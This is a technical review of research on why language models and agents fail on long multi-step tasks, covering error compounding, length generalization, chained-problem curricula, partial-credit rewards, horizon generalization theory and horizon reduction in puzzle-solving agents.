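An old mistake can ruin a task even if every later step is correct. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write the record's position in the sequence, add two integers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of these position numbers in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting correctly from the wrong number.

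Reminding the model of the true count before every message corrected it within one or two steps. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable in a related experiment, where the model never returned to the right count in 5 of 15 runs. The reminders came from a program that had the correct answer, and an agent working on a real project would rarely have such a program.

Serval also found that some parts of the task degrade more than others. The rate of first errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, partly because the later repeats were further from the originals. The additions showed no clear change. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in every run, but the additions were about as accurate as before. A single per-step accuracy figure can therefore hide the one component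 that will make a long task fail. Agents often encounter irrelevant text in web pages and error messages, so a count or a list of finished subtasks may be more fragile in use than in training episodes without such text.

### Short sums, long sums and parity

Researchers studied generalization to longer problems well before reasoning models existed, mostly in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Two standard tasks are adding integers and finding the parity of a bit string (whether its number of ones is even or odd). Transformers often learned these tasks at the lengths they were trained on but failed at longer ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reviews this work and interprets the failures as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts that work only at the training lengths instead of the underlying algorithm.

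Parity, for example, is difficult to compute directly because every bit affects the result, so a network that answers immediately has to combine all the bits in a fixed number of layers. If the network instead writes out the running parity after each bit, in what researchers call a scratchpad, each step needs only the previous parity and the next bit, whether the string has 10 bits or 1,000.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) showed that worked examples in the prompt can help a model solve longer problems than the examples themselves. Anil and colleagues described parity as a series of coin flips and gave Google's LaMDA model a few worked examples. With examples as short as three flips, the largest LaMDA model could write a correct scratchpad for 20 flips without any fine-tuning. The model did not do well without fine-tuning on another task, tracking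 the values of variables through a series of assignments. Adding worked examples to the prompt during fine-tuning did not improve its generalization to longer problems on that task.

Later work has studied when a scratchpad helps. A model must be able to find the next piece of input, and each step should depend on only a few earlier tokens. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) added a pointer to each line of the scratchpad to mark the next bit. A model trained on strings of up to 30 bits could then handle longer ones, but at lengths such as 55 bits its success depended on the random seed used in training. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) varied the number of earlier tokens that determine an answer. Models trained on answers that depended on at most four or six tokens generalized almost perfectly to longer inputs, provided the answers depended on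 no more tokens than in training.

Several studies also found that models generalize better when they write a sum starting from its last digit, because each new digit then depends only on two input digits and a carry the model has already worked out.

This research suggests that a chain of thought can let a model trained on short problems solve long ones, if the chain breaks each problem into steps that look alike at every length. It doesn't show that reasoning models will find such steps on their own. Researchers who knew the right algorithm designed the scratchpads for parity, whereas an outcome reward reinforces any method that works at the training length.

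### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

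The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and other models, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. Thinking models solved larger puzzles than versions without thinking, but accuracy eventually fell to zero for both. Near that point, the thinking models began to use fewer tokens, though they were far from the limit. The team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

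Performance can collapse abruptly without a sudden loss of ability. The table shows what p^H predicts for the Tower of Hanoi if accuracy per move stays constant.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.5% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for only the first moves of a ten-disk solution and varying how many moves were requested. The researchers labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not recite a memorized answer. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a way that fitted a model of small random errors accumulating.

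Apple also found that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help them. This suggests that the models already had a correct plan but made errors carrying it out, since an algorithm should have helped if they had failed to find a plan. Sinha and colleagues argue for this explanation because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. However, random errors don't explain why the models used fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles.

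Critics also objected to the test itself. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some starting positions had no solution, so failures on them are not evidence about reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes failures to the requirement to write out every move. When the models could answer with a short program that prints the moves, they solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This test was preliminary. Since the standard program is easy to find in textbooks, the result shows that the models knew the algorithm but not that they could follow it for 32,767 moves.

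The output limit explains only part of the collapse. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would need about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But performance fell sharply beyond about eight disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens.

The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. The Comment notes that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles have shorter solutions but require searching among many possible moves. A model can therefore make more than 100 correct moves in one puzzle and fail much earlier in another. The compounding formula fits this pattern only if p differs from puzzle to puzzle.

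Removing the history can limit the damage. In a method that *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition, the model sees only the current position, makes one move, writes the new position and starts again from that position in a fresh context. The text of earlier mistakes can't then influence later moves, but if the model writes a position wrongly, it has no earlier record from which to discover the error.

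Newer models go further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not collapse at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a water-jug puzzle, and no model solved the fifth. On logic problems that require satisfying many conditions at once, most models failed from the third level, but GPT-5 Pro had a perfect record up to the sixth.

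The newest models in that study date from late 2025. The token limit did not rise with difficulty, so some failures may again reflect the length of the answer. Still, the models' ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro collapsed on the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, although GPT-5 had added up more than 2,000 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test. A model may be reliable over thousands of steps of one kind but not over far fewer steps of another.

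## Training on long problems built from short ones

Developers have plenty of short problems whose answers a program can check, but long ones are scarce and expensive to write. They can make long problems by joining short ones, so that the answer to each supplies a number in the next. The joined problem can be any length, and a program can still check its final answer.

### Three school problems in a row

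Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, built chains of this kind from GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems. One of their examples has three parts:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes. How much did she earn? (12 × 50/60 = $10)
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the previous answer, or $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? (100 − 50 − 15 − 30 = $5)
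3. Twice a week, James writes a letter to each of two friends. Each letter has as many pages as the previous answer. How many pages does he write in a year? (5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040)

The model sees all three questions in one prompt and gets a reward only if its last answer is 1,040. If it wrongly gives Weng $12 and does everything else correctly, its last answer is 3,120 pages and it gets no reward.

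Carrying answers forward is a separate skill from solving each problem. In a chain of five problems, the untrained model correctly worked out that Peter had spent $20 on popsicles and ice cream. The next problem should have used that 20 as the starting number of gallons of root beer, but the model divided it by 4 and started with 5.

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model in the main experiment solved 82.8% of single problems. If solving a pair required only solving each problem separately, the model would have solved about 69% of pairs (82.8% × 82.8%), but it solved 35.1%. For chains of three, the same calculation gives about 57%, and the model solved 20.1%.

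Motwani and colleagues therefore add a factor to the compounding formula:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the chance that the model solves all of the first j problems, and p is its chance of solving a problem on its own. The new factor, σ_j, is the chance that it handles the extra difficulty of being at position j in a chain. The results for pairs imply that σ_2 was about 0.51. Some of the shortfall from 1 may arise because inserting a new number into a problem can make the problem itself harder.

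### A curriculum over chain length

Motwani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. They trained it for 200 steps on single problems, then for 200 steps on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. For comparison, they used the same amount of compute to train each of three other copies, one on single problems only, one on a mixture of all five lengths, and one on chains of five only. The table gives the percentage of chains that each model solved.

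| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
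| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The full curriculum raised accuracy on chains of six to eight problems, which were not in its training data, from almost zero to between 2% and 4%. The model whose training stopped at chains of three gives stronger evidence of horizon generalization. Its accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 8.6%, about four-fifths of the full curriculum's gain at that length.

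Dividing the accuracy at length five by the accuracy at length four roughly estimates how often the model solves the fifth problem after solving the first four. This was 53% before training, 55% after the curriculum up to length three, and 52% after the curriculum up to length five. The gain on chains of five therefore seems to have come from solving the earlier problems more reliably. The model solved few long chains, so these percentages are imprecise.

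The trained model also did much better than the untrained one on chains of six to eight when each had 128 attempts. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence of a new ability, because earlier research had found that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model produce solutions it could already find in enough attempts. But training could also create a large gap at 128 attempts by making rare solutions more frequent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 12% chance of solving it within 128, while one that solves it once in 50 has a 92% chance.

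These chains have many dependent steps but few tokens. The researchers allowed 768 tokens for a single problem and 1,536 for a chain of five, whereas DeepScaleR's first training stage allowed about 8,000.

### Transfer to other tests

Training on chains of school problems also improved results on quite different tests. In the table, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and LongBench-v2 consists of questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Hash-hop tests whether a model can follow links between random strings in a shuffled list.

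| Test | Untrained | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| LongBench-v2 | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| Hash-hop | 16.0% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |

The doubled average score on AIME 2024 was a rise from about 1.5 correct answers to about 3 on a test of only 30 problems. On AIME 2025, training on chains was barely better than training on single problems. The gains on the long-context tests were also small, though the training included no long texts. Accuracy on geometry problems fell slightly, from 3.7% to 2.6%.

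To investigate the AIME gain, Motwani and colleagues drew each solution as a graph of calculations. Problems the model solved before training averaged 6.75 successive calculations in depth, compared with 10.3 for those it solved only after training. The newly solved problems were also narrower, with fewer intermediate results to keep track of at once. One would expect this pattern from practice on chains that pass along a single number, but the comparison covers very few problems.

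The method also improved two other models. Llama-3.2-3B went from solving 11.8% of pairs to 35.3%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over four chain lengths rose from 45.5% to 50.7% after training on chains of harder maths problems, and to 47.8% after ordinary training on single problems.

### Why reward vanishes as the chain grows

Motwani and colleagues explain the need for a curriculum with a theory about noise in the training signal. Each update is an estimate, based on a batch of attempts, of the change that would improve the model. When reward comes only at the end, the strength of the signal relative to the noise depends on how many attempts succeed:

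signal-to-noise ratio ∝ N × s_h

N is the number of attempts in the batch, and s_h is the chance of completing a chain of length h. If the model gets each link right half the time, it completes a chain of 20 links about once in a million attempts and a chain of 40 about once in a trillion. N therefore has to grow exponentially with h to keep the training signal equally clear. Even with no noise, the improvement from one update would shrink exponentially with h.

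A curriculum avoids this by moving to the next length only when the model gets the newest link right often enough to meet the final goal. To complete half of all 20-link chains, the model needs an error rate of at most 3.4% per link. For 40-link chains, the maximum is 1.7%. Most attempts reach the newest link, so the batch only has to be large enough to contain some of the rare errors there. The required batch size is proportional to 1 divided by the error rate, so doubling the chain length roughly doubles the batch. Rewarding every correct step gives the same scaling.

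The theory assumes that each depth has its own parameters. Training on chains shorter than j can raise p, the skill of solving single problems, but it cannot change σ_j. In the theory, a model that learns to carry answers forward in chains of three gets no better at carrying an answer into a fourth problem. The theory therefore rules out, by assumption, any transfer of this skill to longer chains. It can show that a curriculum beats training at full length, but not how many stages a real model needs.

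The experiment gives a weak hint of such transfer. After answering three problems correctly, the untrained model got the fourth right about 33% of the time. Training on chains of up to three problems raised this to 41%, a larger gain than the small improvement on single problems would explain. The gain could still be due to chance because there were so few successes.

The failure of direct training also fits the theory imperfectly. The untrained model solved 3.6% of chains of five. If all chains were equally hard, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, which would provide a weak but real training signal. The theory also predicts that training on a mixture of lengths should be slower than a curriculum, by a factor roughly equal to the greatest length, but in the experiment the mixture made the model much worse on pairs, solving 12.7% instead of 35.1%. Each training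 step used only one problem, so very noisy updates may have spoiled the comparison runs. Larger batches might have narrowed the curriculum's lead.

### Replacing long examples with short ones

Motwani and colleagues also tested how many long examples the curriculum needs. They built four training sets of 400 examples each, mixing chains of one to four problems in different proportions, and trained at each length until accuracy stopped improving.

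| Examples of length 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Accuracy, chains of three | Accuracy, chains of four | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 37.8% | 16.6% | 415,940 |
| 150 / 115 / 85 / 50 | 33.7% | 15.0% | 532,610 |
| 175 / 100 / 75 / 50 | 38.4% | 16.1% | 515,110 |
| 200 / 125 / 50 / 25 | 33.7% | 15.5% | 550,730 |

When trained on a quarter as many chains of four, the model scored about one point lower on chains of four and four points lower on chains of three. The three skewed sets needed fewer long examples but 24% to 32% more training tokens. A much smaller model showed a similar trade-off when it was taught to multiply numbers of different lengths.

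The extra compute went mostly into shorter chains. With the set of 175, 100, 75 and 50 examples, the model reached nearly the same accuracy after training on chains of four for 70 steps instead of 150, but it trained for twice as many steps on pairs and on chains of three. This didn't save compute, because a chain of four is only a little longer than a chain of three. If the longest episodes took a thousand times as many tokens as the short ones, the same substitution would save just over half the compute. However, the experiment never reduced the number of long examples to zero.

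### What *R-HORIZON* found in stronger models

The 3-billion-parameter model might have struggled with chains only because it was weak. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models on similar chains, built so that each problem keeps its original numbers. If the answer to one problem is 42 and the next problem needs the number 17, the prompt replaces 17 with a variable and defines that variable as the previous answer minus 25. A model that solved the earlier problem correctly then has to do exactly the original calculation. In the benchmark, a chain counts as solved only if every answer is right.

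DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 87.3% on single problems to 24.6% on chains of five. Compounding alone would predict about 51%, the chance of solving five problems in a row at the single-problem rate. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 92.3% to 29.2% on the same test. On AIME 2024, however, it solved 93.7% of single problems and 69.2% of chains of five, close to the 72% that compounding predicts. The extra difficulty from chaining evidently varies between test sets, even for the same model.

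Some of the drop may come from how the models used their tokens. The limit was 64K tokens for a whole chain, or about 13K per problem in a chain of five, though the researchers chose it to avoid cutting answers off. Models tended to spend more tokens on the early problems and often stopped after answering only some of the questions. They relatively rarely miscalculated the linking variable, but ordinary reasoning errors within problems increased rapidly.

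The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with a 40K-token limit, rewarding only the last answer in each chain.

| Training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 16.4% | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Pairs | 65.4% | 34.1% | 95.4% | 21.4% |
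| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems made the model much better at AIME 2024 problems but no better at pairs of them. Training on pairs doubled accuracy on pairs and added another 7.5 points on single AIME 2024 problems. Some of that extra gain could come from more practice, since each attempt at a pair covers two problems. On AIME 2025, the extra gain was only 1.7 points.

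The results on chains of eight problems are good evidence of generalization to more steps. After training on chains of four, the model solved half of the chains of eight, not far below the 64% that compounding predicts from its accuracy on single problems. After training on pairs, it solved 21.4%. Training on chains of four therefore closed most of the gap to the predicted accuracy, but training on pairs did not. The model learned in part to use tokens more economically, since *R-HORIZON* found that training on joined problems led to shorter responses and a more even division of tokens among the problems.

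Rewarding a chain in training only when every answer was right, rather than whenever the last one was, raised accuracy on pairs of AIME 2024 problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. A chain with a wrong intermediate answer no longer earns credit under this stricter reward, but a chain with three right answers and a wrong last one still earns none.

### Rewarding progress through a hard problem

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a long problem already exists and the model almost never solves it. The method gives the model partial credit for reaching intermediate results from a reference solution.

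Before training, a language model turns the reference solution into a list of points, such as a derived inequality or a finished case. During training, the program divides each attempt into segments, and a judge model counts the points reached by the end of each one. The reward is then

reward of a segment = points reached by its end − points reached by its start.

Suppose a task has ten points, and an attempt has reached 2, 5, 5 and 6 of them by the end of its four segments. Each segment is rewarded for the points it adds, so the rewards are 2, 3, 0 and 1. An outcome reward would give the whole attempt zero because it didn't reach all ten.

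This scheme could teach a model to collect intermediate points without finishing, or penalize it for finding a shorter solution. Fu and colleagues prevent both problems by giving credit for earlier points once the model reaches a later result that makes them unnecessary. A correct final answer earns credit for every point. They prove that this reward has the same best policies as an outcome reward, provided some policy can reliably reach the answer.

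Their analysis of outcome rewards agrees with that of Motwani and colleagues. If each of n points has an independent chance p of success, the number of attempts needed for a clear signal grows as 1/p^n. With a reward for each segment, the signal weakens far more slowly, and can even strengthen as the task gets longer if its parts are independent.

On synthetic maths problems with a controllable number of operations, progressive point matching outperformed the outcome reward only when the problems were longer. With 8 operations, the success rate was 65% with progressive point matching and 68% with the outcome reward. With 16 operations, it was 42% with progressive point matching and 8% with the outcome reward.

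The hardest test used competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts with 8K tokens. With an outcome reward, GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so only about 0.2% of attempts could contribute to training. Progressive point matching raised this to about 95%. The table shows results with 16K tokens. POPE, the best of the other methods, includes the opening of a reference solution in half of its training prompts.

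| Training method | Training limit | Single attempt | At least one of 8 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 4K or 8K | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE | 4K | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Progressive point matching | 4K | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| Progressive point matching | 8K | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The model trained at 4K solved only 0.5% of problems at its training limit, and its accuracy rose sevenfold from that low base when it had four times as many tokens. It had learned useful parts of solutions but had no room to finish them at 4K. The model trained at 8K tended to guess early and stop. Fu and colleagues suggest that the 8K limit rewarded haste because it left just enough room for a complete answer, whereas at 4K nearly all the reward came from intermediate points. Rewarding intermediate points may avoid the damage that Zavidnyi and colleagues found when they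 trained with low token limits and outcome rewards.

The advantage was much less clear on problems the model could already solve some of the time. After training at 8K and testing at 16K, progressive point matching scored 53.5% on AIME 2025, below GRPO's 56.0%, and 37.9% on HMMT 2025, above GRPO's 35.4%. The method also needs a reference solution for every training problem and a judge that can recognize the points in it.

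### How far the chains resemble real work

In a chain of exercises, the prompt lists every subproblem in order, each complete except for a single number, so the model doesn't have to work out what to do next. Someone fixing an unfamiliar program has to find the subproblems first, and may spend most of the time working out which part of the code matters. Motwani and colleagues call their setting "relatively artificial" and acknowledge that what counts as a step is still vague.

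Each exercise also has one right answer, which does not depend on the exercises that follow. A developer who chooses a database in the first week of a project has no such answer. The database might work well for a month and then make an important feature very difficult to build. Training on chains can teach a model to carry a result forward accurately, but it provides no practice in choosing between workable options by considering their later consequences.

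Long tasks also require models to look back at earlier work, but chains of short problems give them few occasions to do so. *R-HORIZON* found that in more than half of cases, models never reflected on anything beyond the current problem. This does little harm in a chain of unrelated exercises, because a wrong answer to one usually still produces a sensible version of the next. When a warning sign did appear in the root beer example, the untrained model ignored it. It calculated that minus 10 gallons remained, concluded that Fred had run out, and went on to the next question.

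Progressive point matching is closer to real work in one respect, because its competition problems are not assembled from exercises and the model must find the intermediate steps itself. But training still requires problems that someone has already solved. The method also assumes that progress is never lost, which is reasonable in mathematics, where a lemma stays proved even if the next idea fails. An agent, however, can delete a file it needs later or break a working feature. Fu and colleagues did not test their method on coding agents, and list this as future work.

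## Training agents on few steps and testing them on many

Unlike a chain of exercises, which a model can read in full from the start, an agent's problem appears a piece at a time, because each action changes the environment the agent has to deal with next. Developers limit the number of turns in a training episode much as they limit tokens. An agent trained on ten turns may cope with fifty if the extra turns call for decisions it has already practised, and for some tasks researchers can prove that it will.

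### Far goals and near goals

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies agents that must reach a given goal, such as a spot in a maze. The paper defines an agent as generalizing over the horizon if acting optimally toward every nearby goal guarantees that it also acts optimally toward every distant one.

The guarantee depends on a property they call planning invariance. An agent has this property if it takes the same action toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the way there:

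π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action a in the current state s. The goal is g, and w is the waypoint that a planner would choose. Suppose the route from a hotel to the station starts with a left turn and crosses a bridge. The correct first action is to turn left, whether the instructions name the bridge or the station. An agent that has only practised walking to the bridge might treat "station" as a new instruction and turn right.

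The proof uses a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from s to g never takes longer than going from s to w and then to g. The distance may differ between the two directions, as on a one-way street. The agent always picks the action that leaves it closest to the goal.

Suppose this agent acts optimally toward every goal less than 10 steps away. If its goal is 18 steps away, the shortest path has a waypoint 9 steps away. Planning invariance means the agent takes the same next action toward the goal as it would toward the waypoint, and that action is optimal because the waypoint is less than 10 steps away. The agent therefore acts optimally toward every goal less than 20 steps away. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 steps, then 80, and so on. Myers and colleagues also prove that a policy without planning invariance may not act optimally toward distant goals, even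 if it does toward nearby ones.

In experiments by Myers and colleagues, a method that builds the triangle inequality into the learned distance generalized well to more distant goals. Adding a planner did not improve the agent's performance, as they had predicted for a planning-invariant policy. Comparing performance with and without a planner could also reveal a weakness in a language agent. If a coding agent does much better when someone breaks the job into subtasks for it, it is not planning invariant, and its success on short jobs is weaker evidence that it will succeed on long ones.

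The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at nearby goals from every starting state. It covers new combinations of start and goal, but not states that the agent has never seen. In a maze, short walks from many starting points can cover every corridor. A coding agent's state may include a program after 300 edits and a context full of old commands, which no ten-turn episode starting from a clean folder will reach. Developers can start short episodes partway through long tasks, as Reasoning Cache does with its stored summaries, but the model must first do the work that leads to those points.

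*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortest-path task designed to separate the effect of greater length from that of unfamiliar surroundings. The map and the length of the routes can be changed independently.

### How much success survives each doubling

Real agents make mistakes, so Myers and colleagues also consider an agent that generalizes imperfectly. They assume its success rate is multiplied by the same factor, η, each time the distance to the goal doubles. If η is 0.9, an agent that always reaches goals 10 steps away reaches 90% of goals at 20 steps and 81% at 40.

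This decline is much slower than the compounding formula predicts. Under that formula, each doubling of distance squares the success rate, which cuts it by a larger proportion than the previous doubling did. The table compares the two assumptions. The last column uses a failure rate chosen to give 90% success at twice the starting distance.

| Distance, as a multiple of the starting distance | η = 0.9 | η = 0.5 | Constant failure rate per step |
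|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 81% | 25% | 81% |
| 16 | 66% | 6% | 43% |
| 64 | 53% | 2% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 0.1% | 0% |

The agents in the first and last columns would be indistinguishable in tests at two and four times the training length. But at 64 times the training length, one would succeed about half the time and the other almost never.

The gentler curve is plausible in navigation, where a wrong turn wastes some time but the agent can head for the goal from wherever it ends up. A constant failure rate is a better guess when mistakes are permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

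Myers and colleagues summarize an agent's range in a single number, Reach, which is the area under the curve of success against distance. Measured in units of the starting distance, it is

Reach = 1 + η / (1 − 2η) if η is below 0.5, and infinite otherwise.

At η = 0.1, Reach is 1.125, barely above the 1 for an agent that does not generalize at all. An agent with infinite Reach can still be unreliable on long tasks. At η = 0.5, Reach is infinite, but the table shows that the agent would reach only about one in a thousand goals at 1,024 times the starting distance.

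### Puzzles that differ only in the number of moves

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that have the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in the number of actions needed to finish.

The experiments included Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. Puzzles with more empty cells take more moves. Other tasks included Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player moves vehicles out of the way so that one car can leave, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the paper.

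Kim and colleagues found that a longer horizon alone was enough to destabilize training. According to another summary, WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), training on puzzles from the two easiest levels was stable, but training on the next two levels, with 20 to 30 empty cells, made performance collapse.

Part of the difficulty is exploration, since the agent must find a complete solution by chance before it earns any reward. Motwani and colleagues described the same vanishing reward for chains of exercises. An agent that makes the right move 80% of the time solves about a third of 5-move puzzles but one in 800 puzzles that take 30 moves.

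The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to success or failure. If an attempt fails because of a mistake at move 28, GRPO makes both the mistake and the 27 correct moves before it less likely. Averaging over many attempts corrects this only if the correct moves also appear in successful attempts, which are rare on long puzzles.

Work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts, suggests that exploration is only part of the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested offline algorithms on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many algorithms still levelled off far below the best possible performance. The paper identifies the horizon as the main cause.

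These algorithms did not have to find their own successes, but long horizons still hindered them. They learn differently from GRPO, so the cause may differ too.

### Macro actions and subgoals

Kim and colleagues stabilized training by reducing the number of decisions in an episode, which they call horizon reduction. One way to do this is with macro actions, which bundle several moves into one turn. An agent that fills three cells per turn finishes a 30-cell puzzle in 10 turns instead of 30. On a website, a macro action might fill in and submit a whole form, which would otherwise take a separate click for every field.

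WisPaper reports that macro actions worked better when the model chose how many moves to bundle than when the number was fixed. This is probably because the number of safe deductions varies as the puzzle progresses. If the agent can work out only two cells from the current board but must fill in three, it has to guess the third.

With macro actions, the agent still has to get the same number of digits right. With 99% accuracy on each cell, it would solve about 74% of 30-cell puzzles whether it filled the cells one at a time or in threes. The benefit must come from something else, such as a clearer training signal or better accuracy when the model works out neighbouring cells together.

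The other way to reduce the horizon is to divide the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 box in Sudoku, and reward the agent as it reaches each one. The agent then keeps its reward for the first eight boxes even if it makes a mistake in the last. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that macro actions and subgoals made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation.

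*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* applies a similar idea in a method called BEACON. It splits each attempt into segments at milestones and gives credit for partial progress within each segment, so a late failure does not count against correct early actions. Like progressive point matching, BEACON requires a way to identify the milestones. This is easy in Sudoku because the rules define the boxes.

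### From 30 empty cells to 45

Agents trained with reduced horizons also did better on puzzles longer than any in their training. WisPaper describes a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve puzzles with 45.

Greater reliability at each step may explain this result even if the agents learned no new skill, and WisPaper gives the same explanation. By the compounding formula, raising accuracy per cell from 95% to 99% raises the share of 45-cell puzzles solved from 10% to 64%.

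Sudoku also nearly meets the conditions of Myers and colleagues' theorem. The board contains everything the agent needs to know, and after 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells becomes one with 30. Only the opening moves involve boards emptier than those in training. By contrast, a long software project usually becomes larger and less familiar to the agent as the work goes on.

The unit used to measure task length also matters. If an agent fills three cells per turn, a 45-cell puzzle takes 15 turns. That is more than the 7 to 10 turns it needed in training, but fewer than the 20 turns an agent filling one cell per turn would need for a 20-cell puzzle. Some apparent generalization to longer tasks may come from actions that let the agent finish in fewer turns.

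The agents did not generalize as well to new kinds of reasoning. According to WisPaper, they struggled when a puzzle required a technique they had not seen in training, such as the X-Wing, which rules out digits by comparing two rows or columns. Horizon reduction does not address this problem, and longer real tasks often require both more steps and new techniques.

### Noise that grows with the number of moves

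Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, analyze why a long episode gives a poor training signal even when the agent sometimes succeeds. In simple form, the update from one episode is

update = (R − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H).

R is the reward for the episode, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and H is the number of turns. Each g is the change to the model that would make one of the actions more likely. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the reward, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to H.

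A 15-turn episode then has three times the variance of a 5-turn episode. Getting an equally clear signal takes three times as many episodes, each three times as long, so the agent has to take nine times as many turns. PPO's critic can help by estimating how much each turn contributed, but it has to learn from the same infrequent rewards. Zheng and colleagues point out that the critic's early estimates are unreliable, and that the update still sums H terms even once the critic is good.

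They propose evolution strategies instead. This method makes many copies of the model, adds a different random change to each copy's parameters, and runs the copies through whole episodes. It then moves the original model toward the changes that earned high rewards. Each episode involves one random change, however many turns it lasts, so the update contains no sum over turns. Training on long puzzles can still be difficult, because the altered copies' rewards differ less as the puzzles get harder.

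Zheng and colleagues tested this on Sudokus with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. Each valid action filled at most one cell, and the agent got a reward only for solving the whole puzzle. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning, using equal computation, on 32 puzzles of each length and tested it on another 32. The two methods were competitive at 5 and 10 cells. At 15 cells, evolution strategies led the best run of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by 12.5 percentage points.

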